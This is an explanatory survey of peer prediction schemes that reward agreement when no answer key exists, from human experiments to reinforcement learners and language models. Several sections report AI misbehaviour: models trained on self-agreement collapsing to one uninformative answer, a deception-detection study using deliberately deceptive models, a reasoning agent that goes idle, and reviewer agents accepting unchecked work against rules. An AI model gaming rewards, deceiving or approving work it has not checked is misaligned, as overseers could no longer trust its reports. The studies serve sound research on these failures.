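The simplest scheme, output agreement, pays two people if their reports match. Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a 2004 computer game where two players labelled the same image and scored when their labels were identical. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) illustrates the scheme's main weakness with a player who recognises an Iberian lynx but does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

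The same thing can happen with only two possible reports. Suppose half of all restaurants are good and half are mediocre, and that 90% of diners like a good one and 60% like a mediocre one. A diner who disliked the food should still think there is a 66% chance that another diner liked it, so output agreement pays this diner to lie.

In 2005, Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a remedy called peer prediction, which treats each report as a prediction of what a peer will report. If one diner liked the food, the probability that another did too is 78%. The scheme therefore converts "liked it" into a prediction of 78% and "disliked it" into one of 66%, then scores the prediction against the peer's actual report.

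The score must come from a proper scoring rule, which pays most on average when the prediction equals the true probability. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) uses the Brier score as an example. If *p* is the true probability and *q* the prediction, a wrong prediction lowers the average Brier score by 2(*p* − *q*)². If the peer is honest, the diner who disliked the food would lose about 0.03 on average by claiming to have liked it, so honesty is a best reply.

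To make the conversion, the designer has to know these probabilities and the agents have to share them, which Lehmann considers unlikely in most applications. Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) removes the designer's need to know them by asking people for both their own answer and a forecast of everyone else's.

### Why an empty answer can pay more

*Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014) tested a scheme of this kind with a story about Halloween. A group of children visits a house that is equally likely to be type A or type B. M&M's make up 20% of the candy at a type A house and 70% at a type B house, and the rest is gummy bears. Each child secretly receives one random piece and tells a clown which kind it was. The clown pays each child based on the child's own report and that of one other child, chosen at random.

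| | Other child reports M&M's | Other child reports gummy bears |
|---|---|---|
| **Child reports M&M's** | 1.50 | 0.10 |
| **Child reports gummy bears** | 0.30 | 1.20 |

Suppose the others are honest. A child with M&M's thinks there is a 59% chance that another child has them too, so she earns 0.92 on average by telling the truth and 0.67 by lying. A child with gummy bears thinks there is a 66% chance that another child has gummy bears, so she earns 0.90 by telling the truth and 0.57 by lying. Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, in which each child earns 0.91 on average.

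If all the children always report M&M's, each gets 1.50, and a child who reported gummy bears instead would get 0.30. This is an uninformative equilibrium, in which reports do not depend on what the agents observed. In another, all the children always report gummy bears and each gets 1.20.

The designer cannot avoid this by changing the four numbers. For honesty to be a strict equilibrium, a match must pay more than a mismatch whichever report the other child gives. So the largest payment in the table is for matching on a particular report, and a group can collect it every time by always giving that report. Honest children sometimes disagree, so they earn less on average.

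The honest equilibrium is also easy to upset. If more than about 21% of a child's peers always report M&M's and the rest are honest, the child does better by reporting M&M's too, even with gummy bears. In a group of three, each child has only two peers, so one child who always reports M&M's makes up half the peers of the other two and exceeds that threshold.

### What people did when paid this way

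Gao and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. After a tutorial and a quiz, 1,988 people played 861 games, most of which lasted 20 rounds. Each player received $1.00 plus a bonus equal to their average payment per round. They stayed in the same group, could not communicate, and saw a summary of the others' past reports.

The experiment had five treatments. One used the payments above. Another paid 1.50 for any match and 0.10 for any mismatch, so that neither fixed answer paid more than the other. Two treatments had groups of four and based each player's payment on all three other reports. In one, unanimous groups earned 0.80 each but a lone dissenter would have earned 0.90, so unanimity was not an equilibrium. In the other, unanimity was an equilibrium but paid only 0.15, while honesty paid 0.50 on average.

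| Payments | Games that ended with fixed answers | Games that ended with honest play |
|---|---|---|
| M&M's match pays most | About 46% (all M&M's) | About 5% |
| Both matches pay the same | 36% (all gummy bears) | Under 4% |
| Unanimity is not an equilibrium | Under 5% (three against one) | None |
| Unanimity pays less than honesty | Under 2% (all M&M's) | None |

With the original payments, the share of games in which everyone always reported M&M's rose from 8% to about 46%. A third of the players used this strategy from the start and another third switched to it. They earned 1.13 on average, compared with the 0.91 they would have earned by reporting honestly.

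Paying the same for either match did not prevent coordination, because gummy bears were slightly more common, at 55% of all candy. With these payments, a child with M&M's does better to report gummy bears once 15% of their peers always do, while a child with gummy bears does better to report M&M's only once 25% always report M&M's. Nearly all the players who began honestly and then changed switched to gummy bears, and some explained afterwards that they had noticed which candy was more common.

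The two treatments with groups of four largely prevented fixed answers but did not produce honest groups. When unanimity was not an equilibrium, more than half the players used a strategy close to choosing at random. When unanimity paid badly, 16% of players were honest throughout, but no group was made up entirely of such players. Making honesty the better-paid equilibrium was therefore not enough to get people to play it.

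In the fifth treatment, each person played alone for a flat 0.90 per round, and two thirds reported honestly throughout. Gao and colleagues conclude that peer prediction may do harm where honesty takes no more effort than strategic play. These players also had no partners to watch or coordinate with, which limits the comparison. Lehmann adds that reporting a piece of candy takes no work, which favours flat pay, whereas a flat fee gives nobody a reason to read an essay carefully. Kong and colleagues object that the players saw the payments but nobody told them about the honest equilibrium, which a real surveyor would have reason to explain.

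Other experiments have been more favourable. In a study by Faltings, Pu and Tran, also from 2014, simple scoring encouraged effort and workers did not seem to coordinate on empty answers. Shnayder, Frongillo and Parkes, who describe the study in *Measuring Performance Of Peer Prediction Mechanisms Using Replicator Dynamics*, suggest that coordinating was harder because the workers had so many possible reports.

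Lehmann reviews over 25 schemes and finds the evidence from people limited and generally weak. Two studies, one of peer grading in a real class and one of online workers, found small but significant gains in data quality. In an experiment by Weaver and Prelec, people saw only their running scores under the Bayesian truth serum, with no explanation. They claimed to recognise fewer made-up names as the survey went on, which suggests that some people can learn to be honest from the payments alone.

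### Subtracting chance agreement

Agents who all give the same fixed answer are paid well because their reports always match. In 2013 Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a scheme that pays only for agreement beyond what chance would produce. It requires each person to report on several similar tasks.

1. Two people report on a task they share. Each gets 1 point if the reports match.
2. The scheme then compares a report by one person on a different task with a report by the other on yet another task. These reports can match only by chance.
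3. Each person loses 1 point if the reports on the unrelated tasks match. With more tasks, the scheme subtracts the average rate of such matches.

With the candy, two honest children at the same house agree 63% of the time. If they visited different houses, they would agree 50.5% of the time. Their average score is the difference between these two rates.

| Behaviour of the two children | Match at the same house | Match at different houses | Average score |
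|---|---|---|---|
| Both honest | 63% | 50.5% | 0.125 |
| Both always report M&M's | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| One honest, one always reports M&M's | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Both report the opposite of what they got | 63% | 50.5% | 0.125 |

Fixed answers now earn nothing, whatever the other child does. If a share *h* of a large population is honest and the rest give fixed answers, honest people earn 0.125*h*. Under replicator dynamics, in which better-paid strategies spread, honesty grows from any starting share above zero. Shnayder and colleagues confirm that honesty's basin of attraction covers all mixtures of honest and fixed reporting whenever there are two possible observations and different people's observations are positively correlated. But honesty may spread slowly at first, because it earns only 0.00125 more than a fixed answer when 1% of the population is honest.

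With more than two grades, graders can gain by reporting two different grades as one. In one of Shnayder and colleagues' examples, graders often confuse grades 0 and 1 but can usually recognise grade 2. Honest graders earn 0.179 on average. If they all report 0 for both lower grades, they earn 0.235, because they agree more often. Honesty is still an equilibrium, but a grader who starts merging the grades loses only 0.003, and merging becomes the better strategy once about 5% of the population does it.

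Correlated agreement, a later version of the scheme, removes this incentive. It counts two reports as agreeing if each makes the other more likely, so a 0 and a 1 count as agreement in this example. Honest graders then also earn 0.235, so they gain nothing by merging the grades. The designer needs to know which pairs of grades are positively correlated, but not the exact probabilities.

### Basins of attraction in course grading

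Shnayder and colleagues tested several schemes using 325,523 assessments that students had made of one another's work in 17 online courses. For each of 104 questions, they fitted a model of how often graders assign each grade to work of a given quality. The questions had between two and five possible grades.

For each model and each scheme, they drew 100 random mixtures of strategies as starting points. The strategies included honesty, giving a fixed grade, merging neighbouring grades, and grading one step too high or too low. They then ran replicator dynamics from each one and counted how many ended in honesty.

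Output agreement and the original peer prediction scheme often led agents away from honest reporting, while correlated agreement had some of the largest and most consistent basins of attraction for honest reporting. Results for the simpler multi-task scheme varied widely between questions, because students confused some of the grades on many of them. A scheme that compares how common a report is among peers with how common it is overall did as well as correlated agreement when each assignment had a very large number of graders, but less well with three, a more typical number.

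Shnayder and colleagues also examined an approach like the one Gao and colleagues had used to stop unanimity from being an equilibrium. Complete unanimity was no longer an equilibrium, but the learning process had attractors very close to it, so a population could still end up almost unanimous.

The size of these basins depends on the strategies that the modeller includes. The study fitted its models to the students' reports and assumed that these were honest. The students were not paid or scored for their grading, so they had little reason to coordinate, but some may have graded carelessly. When honesty tied with another strategy that uses the same information, the study broke the tie in favour of honesty.

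### Agents that learn while they report

Replicator dynamics describes a large population. Feng, Yu and Chen (2022), in *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents*, studied two individual learners, Alice and Bob, who see correlated signals of 0 or 1 in each round. Alice gains a point if her report matches Bob's current report, and loses a point if it matches his previous one. Bob is scored the same way. Each can report the signal truthfully, report its opposite, always report 1 or always report 0.

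Feng and colleagues first show that, for any scheme that looks back over a fixed number of rounds, some pairs of no-regret learners never settle on honesty. Alice and Bob could follow a sequence of reports fixed in advance and unrelated to their signals, and neither would have earned appreciably more by sticking to any single option.

Feng and colleagues consider learners that choose according to the total each option would have earned so far, and almost always choose an option whose total is far ahead. These learners include multiplicative weights with a fixed learning rate. Feng and colleagues prove that two such learners end up either both telling the truth or both reporting the opposite of the truth.

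The proof works because an agent that always gives the same answer cannot keep accumulating points. If Alice always reports 1, she gains a point whenever Bob reports 1 but loses it in the next round, so her total stays between −1 and 1 however long they play. The totals for reporting the truth and for reporting its opposite always sum to zero, so at any point at least one of them is zero or positive.

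If both learners lean towards reporting the truth, that strategy's total reward keeps growing for both, by an average of 0.125 per round if their signals are like those in the candy example. If Alice leans towards the truth and Bob towards its opposite, the totals for both strategies fall until one learner switches. Chance eventually leads them to the same strategy, and its growing total then keeps them using it.

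The designer can't tell from agreement alone whether the pair is telling the truth or reversing it, but could tell by knowing which signal is more common. The theorem covers only two possible signals, and the learners must know what all four options would have earned. A later revision added the condition that the chance of choosing another option must fall quickly enough as the leading option's total pulls ahead. Without this condition, the probability of choosing the leading option still tends to one, but the learners might never stop occasionally choosing other options.

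### When agents know more than they can report

All these results assume that what an agent observes is itself one of the possible reports. But a grader who must choose "pass" or "fail" has formed a much more detailed impression of the essay. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (Frongillo, Kash and Monroe, 2025) shows that output agreement works much worse when agents observe more than they can report.

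In their main example, each grader's impression is the sum of the essay's quality and an individual error. Quality and error each follow a bell curve centred on zero. Suppose the teacher asks for a pass whenever the impression is above 0.1. A grader with an impression of 0.11 should pass the essay, but knows that a positive impression probably comes partly from a positive error. The chance that another grader's impression is above 0.1 is only about 48%, so "fail" is more likely to match the other grader's report.

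Graders just above the line therefore start to fail essays, which raises the effective line to, say, 0.13. Graders just above the new line then have the same reason to switch, so the line keeps rising until everyone fails everything. If the line starts below zero, it falls until everyone passes everything. A line at exactly zero is an equilibrium, but the slightest error sets off one of these two processes. Output agreement therefore has no honest basin of attraction here, although it could have a small one in the models with two signals.

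Subtracting chance agreement reverses the drift. As fewer essays pass, a matching "pass" is less likely to be a coincidence and so earns more. From any finite starting point, the passing line returns to zero, where half the essays pass. Reports stay informative, but the teacher cannot choose the standard. Frongillo and colleagues find the same restriction in two schemes that are more elaborate. They recover some flexibility by asking for three grades, scoring them with correlated agreement, and then converting them to pass or fail.

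### Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Developers of language models face the same problem when they have no answer key. One method, test-time reinforcement learning, uses output agreement among copies of one model. The model answers the same question several times, and training rewards each answer that agrees with the majority.

If the reward for an answer is the chance that another copy of the model gives it too, the most common answer earns the most and becomes more common. If the model gives the right answer 40% of the time and one particular wrong answer 45% of the time, training will favour the wrong answer. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that a majority reward drives the probability of the model's initially most likely answer to one, whether or not it is correct. The method can therefore help on questions where the model gives the right answer more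 often than any particular wrong one.

Training can also lead a model to give the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, after 846 training steps on science questions. Asked for the amount of sucrose in a solution, it correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. It also gave 0 for the maximum speed of a wheel, after deriving the right formula. Both answers earned the full reward because all the copies gave 0. Separate agents would have to find such an answer by trial and error, with no guarantee that the others would follow, but copies share their parameters, so each training step changes all of them at once.

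Some changes to the training help. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that the accuracy of majority votes fell sharply when models were trained on them, but stayed stable under its own method, which also uses rephrased questions. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) studies a bonus for rare answers. The usual training algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards within its group of answers. A fixed bonus prevented collapse when it was added before this division, but not when it was added afterwards.

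Majority rewards sometimes work nearly as well as an answer key, and *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) tries to explain when they can replace one. It examines whether the errors in the votes share a component across a whole batch of questions. Unrelated errors would tend to cancel out in training, but answering 0 to every question is an error that all the questions share.

### Is truth-telling a dominant strategy?

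Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) make a stronger claim in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, for a scheme with several different models. One model answers questions, and three others judge whether each answer is correct. The scheme rewards the judges by comparing their verdicts. The paper states that truth-telling is a dominant strategy for each judge and that learning converges to a unique, truthful Nash equilibrium.

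The payments come from a method by Yuqing Kong. For each pair of judges, the scheme divides the tasks into two groups and counts the verdicts in each.

| | Second judge says "correct" | Second judge says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| **First judge says "correct"** | *a* | *b* |
| **First judge says "incorrect"** | *c* | *d* |

It then calculates the determinant *ad* − *bc* for each group and pays the judge the product of the two determinants. The determinant is large when the verdicts tend to move together and close to zero when they are unrelated.

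Suppose the second judge always says "correct". Then *b* and *d* are zero, so the determinant is zero and the first judge earns nothing, whether it tells the truth, lies or gives a fixed answer. If all the judges give fixed answers, none can gain by changing, so this is a Nash equilibrium and the truthful equilibrium is not unique.

Truth-telling is never worse than another strategy here, provided each judge uses the same strategy on every task. But it is not strictly dominant, because it earns nothing extra when the other judges' reports carry no information. It is not weakly dominant either, because it never beats reversing every verdict. Reversal changes the sign of both determinants, which leaves their product the same.

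The same test, applied to the candy, shows how the schemes differ. In this table, all the other children always report M&M's.

| Scheme | Average reward for an honest child | Reward for also always reporting M&M's |
|---|---|---|
| Output agreement | 0.45 | 1 |
| Gao and colleagues' original payments | 0.84 | 1.50 |
| Agreement minus chance agreement | 0 | 0 |
| Determinant payments | 0 | 0 |

The better schemes remove the penalty for honesty, but no scheme that pays only according to the reports can make honesty strictly better when the other reports are unrelated to what an agent saw. In that case, the expected payment for a given report does not depend on what the agent saw. For honesty to be strictly better, "M&M's" would need the higher expected payment for a child with M&M's, and "gummy bears" would need the higher expected payment for a child with gummy bears, which is impossible if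 the payments are the same for both children.

*Theorist Toolbox* (2026), a paper on AI tools for research in economic theory, describes a scheme that failed for a related reason. One of the tools proposed a way to reward honest grading, but it scored each grader against a quantity constructed to be independent of what that grader had seen. Under such a score, always giving the same report weakly dominates honesty, and the tool's internal reviewer rejected the proposal.

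The regret bound in the previous section gives no guarantee for learning agents here, because the smallest advantage of honesty is zero. The incentive is also weak when the other judges are rarely informative. If they are truthful 10% of the time and otherwise give a fixed answer, the reward for honesty under determinant payments falls to 1% of its full value, because both determinants shrink by a factor of ten. If the scheme instead subtracts chance agreement, the reward falls to 10%.

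Chen and colleagues partly avoid this problem in their convergence proof by assuming that the judges start and stay near truthful behaviour. Their experiments also began with models that already had some ability to judge answers. Each judge updated its probabilities over ten rounds while its underlying model stayed fixed, and a majority vote decided the final verdict.

| Test | Best alternative method | Peer elicitation |
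|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The weaker judges improved most, one of them from 57% to 86% on ARC-Challenge. On GPQA, which offers four options per question, all the methods did worse than random guessing. These results show that peer scoring can help judges that start with useful information, but not that judges would recover once all of them gave fixed answers.

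### Using one model's answer to predict another's

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies peer prediction to long written answers, which rarely match word for word. A separate and often much smaller model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one model's answer, first without and then with another model's answer as input. The model that wrote the input answer is scored by the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An honest and informative answer should make other answers to the same question easier to predict.

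Their first theorem shows that if the models and the expert share the same beliefs about how answers are related, honesty is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium has a higher expected payoff. This is weaker than showing that honesty is a dominant strategy. A second theorem allows beliefs to differ and shows that honesty is approximately an equilibrium if there are enough models and experts.

The first theorem applies to experts that report accurate probabilities for how the models actually behave. If an expert does not adapt to that behavior, uninformative answers can score higher than honest ones. In the candy example, honest children would score about 0.03 on average with an expert that expects honest reports. If all the children always reported M&M's, the same expert would keep treating each report as evidence for the next, and each child would score about 0.27. Qiu and colleagues'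 method includes a reward that could also train the experts, but their experiments did not use it.

Qiu and colleagues first trained Llama-3.1-8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train it to prefer the answer with the higher peer prediction score. The scores came from an expert model with only 0.135 billion parameters. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy, and worked better than asking either the same small model or a 7-billion-parameter model to judge the answers directly. The answers came from four copies of the model, only one of which was told to deceive, and the scores were fixed before training began. The experiment therefore did not test whether models that keep learning from one another's answers would drift towards empty answers.

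The method also detected deception by models over 100 times the size of the expert, while direct judges did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert has to rely more on the answer it is shown, so a misleading answer harms its predictions more and earns a lower score.

Larger experts did not make the scores more accurate. The correlation between an answer's score and its correctness was 0.19 with an expert of 0.5 billion parameters, but −0.04 with 3 billion and −0.16 with 7 billion. A direct judge with 7 billion parameters reached 0.24. Qiu and colleagues also compared average scores with average accuracy and found correlations of 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge.

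Qiu and colleagues also varied the number of deceptive models in a group of four. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest models, but two or three deceivers scored better. With a much smaller expert, of 0.36 billion parameters, the honest models still scored better when two of the four were deceptive, but results were mixed when three were. When they instead changed only one model's answers, honesty raised that model's score on average in every group they tested with the smaller expert.

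## Teams of reinforcement learners and language-model agents

Agents can settle on the wrong equilibrium even when they all receive the same reward. They have no conflict of interest in that case, so the failure comes from how they learn. Researchers have studied this failure since the 1990s in games with a few actions. Teams of language models fail in ways that look similar, but for different reasons.

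### The climbing game

*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) introduced the climbing game, a standard example. Two agents each choose A, B or C, and both receive the number in the table.

| | Column agent plays A | Column agent plays B | Column agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row agent plays A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Row agent plays B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
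| **Row agent plays C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

"Both play A" is the best outcome and an equilibrium. The only other pure equilibrium is "both play B", which earns 7.

An independent learner ignores its partner and, like the Q-learning bidders in the auctions, keeps one estimated value for each of its own actions. Early in learning, both agents choose almost at random, so each estimate approaches the action's average reward against a random partner.

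| Action | Row agent's average | Column agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | −6.3 |
| B | −7.7 | −5.7 |
| C | 3.7 | 1.7 |

Action A looks bad because its average payoff combines the 11 with the −30 that an agent gets when its partner tries B, so both agents turn to C. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this problem relative overgeneralisation, in which the actions of a worse equilibrium earn more than those of a better one when averaged over the partner's possible actions.

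A is the row agent's best action only if the column agent plays it at least about 65% of the time, assuming the column agent splits its other choices evenly between B and C. The column agent's threshold is about 61%. Agents that start by choosing at random play A 33% of the time. They would have a better chance of learning to play A without the safe option, C. If they could choose only A or B, A would be the better choice against any partner that played it more than 47% of the time.

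In Claus and Boutilier's simulation, the agents started with C and then moved to B. When the row agent plays C, the column agent gets 6 from B and only 5 from C, so it switches to B. The row agent can then get 7 from B, so it switches too. The agents can't get from 7 to 11 in the same way, by switching one at a time with each switch raising the payoff. Suppose each agent now plays B but still explores in 5% of rounds by picking one of the three actions at random. The row agent then averages −28.8 when it plays A and 6.3 when it plays B.

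Claus and Boutilier proved that agents like these reach some equilibrium with near certainty if their exploration fades in a suitable way, but it need not be the best one. Agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every pair of actions did little better in their tests. Such an agent may have learned a value of 11 for "both play A", but it weights that value by how often it has seen its partner play A.

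A companion example, the penalty game, has two outcomes worth 10 and a safe one worth 2, and agents incur a penalty if each aims for a different outcome worth 10. Against a partner who acts at random, the actions that can earn 10 look better than the safe action only if the penalty is below 8. As the penalty grew, the agents reached a good equilibrium less often.

Later algorithms have had mixed success with the climbing game. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examines a popular aid, the centralized critic, which estimates value using every agent's action during training. It did not help, because each agent's expected update still averages over its partner's current behavior. Both agents ended up playing C with or without the critic, an outcome that is not an equilibrium of the game above.

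Other methods do reach the outcome worth 11. *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) gives less weight to bad results, since the partner's exploration may have caused them. Its agents scored 275 over 25 rounds, the best possible total, while other scores in its comparison were 150 and 175. In *AgentMixer* (2024), most methods got stuck, but two that coordinate the agents' choices succeeded. One of these lets an agent see its partner's action before choosing, so it doesn't have to guess. Optimism can fail when there are several best outcomes. In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier's purely optimistic agents did poorly because each aimed for an outcome worth 10 and they had no way to agree on which one.

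*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) has language models write each agent's policy as a short program. In the published run, both programs always play the action worth 11 and include a commitment to keep doing so in their comments. *QSIM* (2026) still uses the climbing game as a test and notes that many algorithms get stuck at safer outcomes. Current methods can therefore solve the game, but plain independent learning still fails for the reason Claus and Boutilier gave.

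### Extra rewards that leave the equilibria unchanged

Designers often speed up learning with extra rewards for progress, a practice called reward shaping. The danger is that agents will pursue the extra rewards instead of the task. Potential-based shaping avoids this. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its potential, and an agent that moves from *s* to *s*′ receives an extra

*F*(*s*, *s*′) = *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*),

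where *γ* is again the weight on future rewards. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this leaves a single agent's best policy unchanged.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, extended the result to several agents. When one adds up the extra rewards over a whole sequence of states, each potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. Only the potential of the starting state, *s*₀, remains:

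shaped return = original return − Φ(*s*₀).

No agent can affect Φ(*s*₀), so each agent ranks its policies as before, whatever the others do. The set of Nash equilibria therefore doesn't change.

Shaping can still change which equilibrium the agents learn. Devlin and Kudenko also prove that a shaped Q-learner behaves exactly like an unshaped one whose initial value estimates include the potentials. Different initial estimates affect only how long a single agent takes to learn, but they can put a team in a different basin of attraction.

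The experiment used a game with one risky and one safe route. The first agent's opening move decides which route both agents take. On the risky route, they earn 10 if they then choose matching actions and −10 if they do not, while the safe route always earns 9. The risky route is worth taking only if they match more than 95% of the time.

One set of potentials encouraged matching and another encouraged mismatching. The table shows the extra rewards at each step, with the potential counted as zero once the episode ends.

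| Route | Potentials that encourage matching | Potentials that encourage mismatching |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, actions match | +5, +5, −15 | +5, −10, 0 |
| Risky, actions differ | +5, −10, 0 | +5, +5, −15 |
| Safe | −5, 0, 0 | −5, 0, 0 |

Every row adds up to −5 under both sets of potentials, so neither set gives any route an overall advantage. But the agents receive the extra reward early and lose it only at the end.

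Devlin and Kudenko ran each version 100 times for 100,000 episodes. Without shaping, the agents learned to match on the risky route 72% of the time. They always did so when the potentials encouraged matching. When the potentials encouraged mismatching, the agents never matched on the risky route and took the safe route instead. They did not settle on mismatching because it is not an equilibrium. In a further test, agents received a bonus of 30 for reaching the mismatched state, and this bonus was not potential-based. These agents learned to mismatch because the bonus had changed the equilibria.

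A designer needs to know roughly where the good equilibrium lies before reward shaping can help. In the climbing game, potentials on states would not help, because there is only one state and every action would receive the same extra reward.

### Three causes that look alike

In the climbing game, the cause of failure is clear from the payoffs. A similar failure in a team of language-model agents could have at least three causes: the team may have reached the wrong one of several equilibria, the reward may favour the bad act whatever the others do, or agents may copy what they see others do. An experimenter can tell these apart by changing a partner's behaviour, and then hiding that behaviour while keeping its effect on rewards.

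| Cause | If the partner behaves differently | If the agent cannot see the partner's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Several equilibria | The agent learns a different action | It still learns a different action, from its rewards |
| Reward favours the bad act regardless | The agent keeps choosing the bad act | It keeps choosing the bad act |
| Imitation | The agent follows the partner | The effect disappears |

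Few studies have run both tests, but their results often allow a reasonable judgement.

### When one agent stops contributing

*Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) studies free-riding, where one agent leaves the effort to another. In its simplest game, both agents receive 1 if at least one works, and an agent that works loses 0.4. Each cell gives the row agent's reward.

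| | Partner works | Partner rests |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent works** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Agent rests** | 1 | 0 |

In this game, an agent gains by working only if its partner rests, whereas the two workers with a bonus gained more from working when their partner worked. The game has two pure equilibria, each with one worker and one free-rider. Under replicator dynamics, the agent that works more often at the start ends up doing all the work.

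Free-riding raises the pair's total reward in this game, from 1.2 when both agents work to 1.6 when only one does. It becomes a problem when partners change, because two agents that have each learned to rest will earn nothing together.

Qu and colleagues found the same pattern in a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Both agents earned 1 when either picked up an onion and 10 when either put one in a pot. Each lost 0.2 for every move it made and 2 for a collision. The agents learned independently with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In all 30 training runs, one agent avoided moving and collected rewards from its partner's work. When the researchers paired agents from different runs, pairs in which both agents had learned to avoid moving performed badly.

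The free-riding almost certainly arises because the game has several equilibria. Resting is not the best response to every partner, since an agent with an idle partner could earn 11 for an onion and would need 55 moves to use that up. To test this directly, one could retrain a free-rider with an idle partner and see whether it starts to work. Qu and colleagues removed the free-riding by training each agent against plausible changes in its partner's behaviour.

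They also tried that remedy on pairs of small language models that discussed school math problems. The share of problems that both models got right rose from 71.0% to 84.8% for one pair and by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points for the other five. These tests measured accuracy and resistance to a misleading partner, so they are weaker evidence about free-riding.

In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined whether language models stop contributing. They studied ReMA, a system in which, over several turns, a planning agent gives instructions and a reasoning agent carries them out. Both agents are the same model with different prompts, and training rewards them only for the final answer. To measure an agent's influence, the researchers blocked the model's attention to one of its messages and recorded how much the predictions for the next message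 changed.

Both agents had substantial influence before training, but the reasoning agent's influence fell almost to zero during training. It often left its messages blank or repeated the plan, while the planning agent did the reasoning. Accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, fell from 75.0% to 74.4%. A prompt that discouraged trivial replies raised accuracy only to 75.6%.

Zhang and colleagues trace part of the problem to the training formula, which divides each dialogue's contribution by its number of turns. If a two-turn and a five-turn dialogue both reach the right answer, each turn of the shorter one gets 2.5 times as much weight. Dialogues with a lazy agent tend to be shorter, so training reinforces laziness. Zhang and colleagues argue that the formula also penalises short dialogues less when the answer is wrong, but by the same arithmetic, each turn of a short failed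 dialogue is penalised more. The bias should therefore favour laziness mainly on problems that the team can already solve.

Removing the division reduced laziness but did not eliminate it, so Zhang and colleagues added a reward for influence and another for restarting after a confused exchange. Their full method averaged 58.4% over seven mathematics tests with a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single trained agent. Either keeping the division or omitting the influence reward lowered accuracy on all four tests they reported for these variants. One of those drops, from 20.0% to 13.3%, was a difference of two problems on a 30-problem test.

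Neither agent saves anything by doing less, so this is not free-riding in the economist's sense. The division by turns works more like a reward that favours the bad act whatever the other agent does. But some laziness remained without it, which suggests that several equilibria also play a part. Once the planning agent does all the reasoning, the other agent's messages no longer affect the answer, and training provides no signal for improving them. Researchers could test this by freezing a planning agent that leaves the calculations undone and training only its partner. If the partner started to calculate, that would point to several equilibria, whereas continued idleness would point to the division by turns. This is hard to test in ReMA itself because the two roles share one set of parameters.

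Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration*, replace the shared reward with a measure of what an agent adds. A "thinker" agent writes out reasoning, and a "solver" agent gives the answer. The thinker's reward is the team's result minus the result when the solver works alone. On MATH500, this raised accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points over a shared reward for all four models tested with one training algorithm. Other results were mixed. On a 40-problem test, accuracy rose from 42.5% to 52.5% for one model and fell from 57.5% to 45.0% for another.

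Li and colleagues prove that subtracting the solver's solo performance does not change the thinker's expected learning signal, because the thinker cannot affect how the solver does alone. The subtraction can only make the signal less noisy, so it leaves the equilibria unchanged, as potential-based shaping does. If the solver has learned to ignore the thinker, the thinker still gains nothing by improving.

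### Approving work without checking it

The language-model judges in the previous section earned rewards based on how their reports compared with one another. Agents can also go wrong when the designer scores them against the truth. Shi and colleagues created a game in which two language-model agents review each other's work over ten episodes. In each episode, each agent solves its own task, exchanges messages with the other, and then accepts or rejects the other's answer. An agent may accept only if it has received the complete log of the other's work. Logs run to thousands of characters, but the messages can carry only about 1,000 in total, so the complete log never arrives and the rules always require rejection.

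The points give the opposite incentive. Both agents receive 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth about the answer, and nothing for following the rules. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, report that answers were correct about 87% of the time in their experiments. With that figure, an agent's expected points are:

| | Peer accepts | Peer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent accepts** | 17.4 | 10 |
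| **Agent rejects** | 10 | 2.6 |

Accepting earns 7.4 more in both columns, so it is strictly dominant. Neither agent needs the other's cooperation to gain from it, although Luo and colleagues call the result collusion. In the game's only equilibrium, both agents break the rules. Dominance helps a designer when the dominant action is the desired one, but here it favors the wrong action just as strongly.

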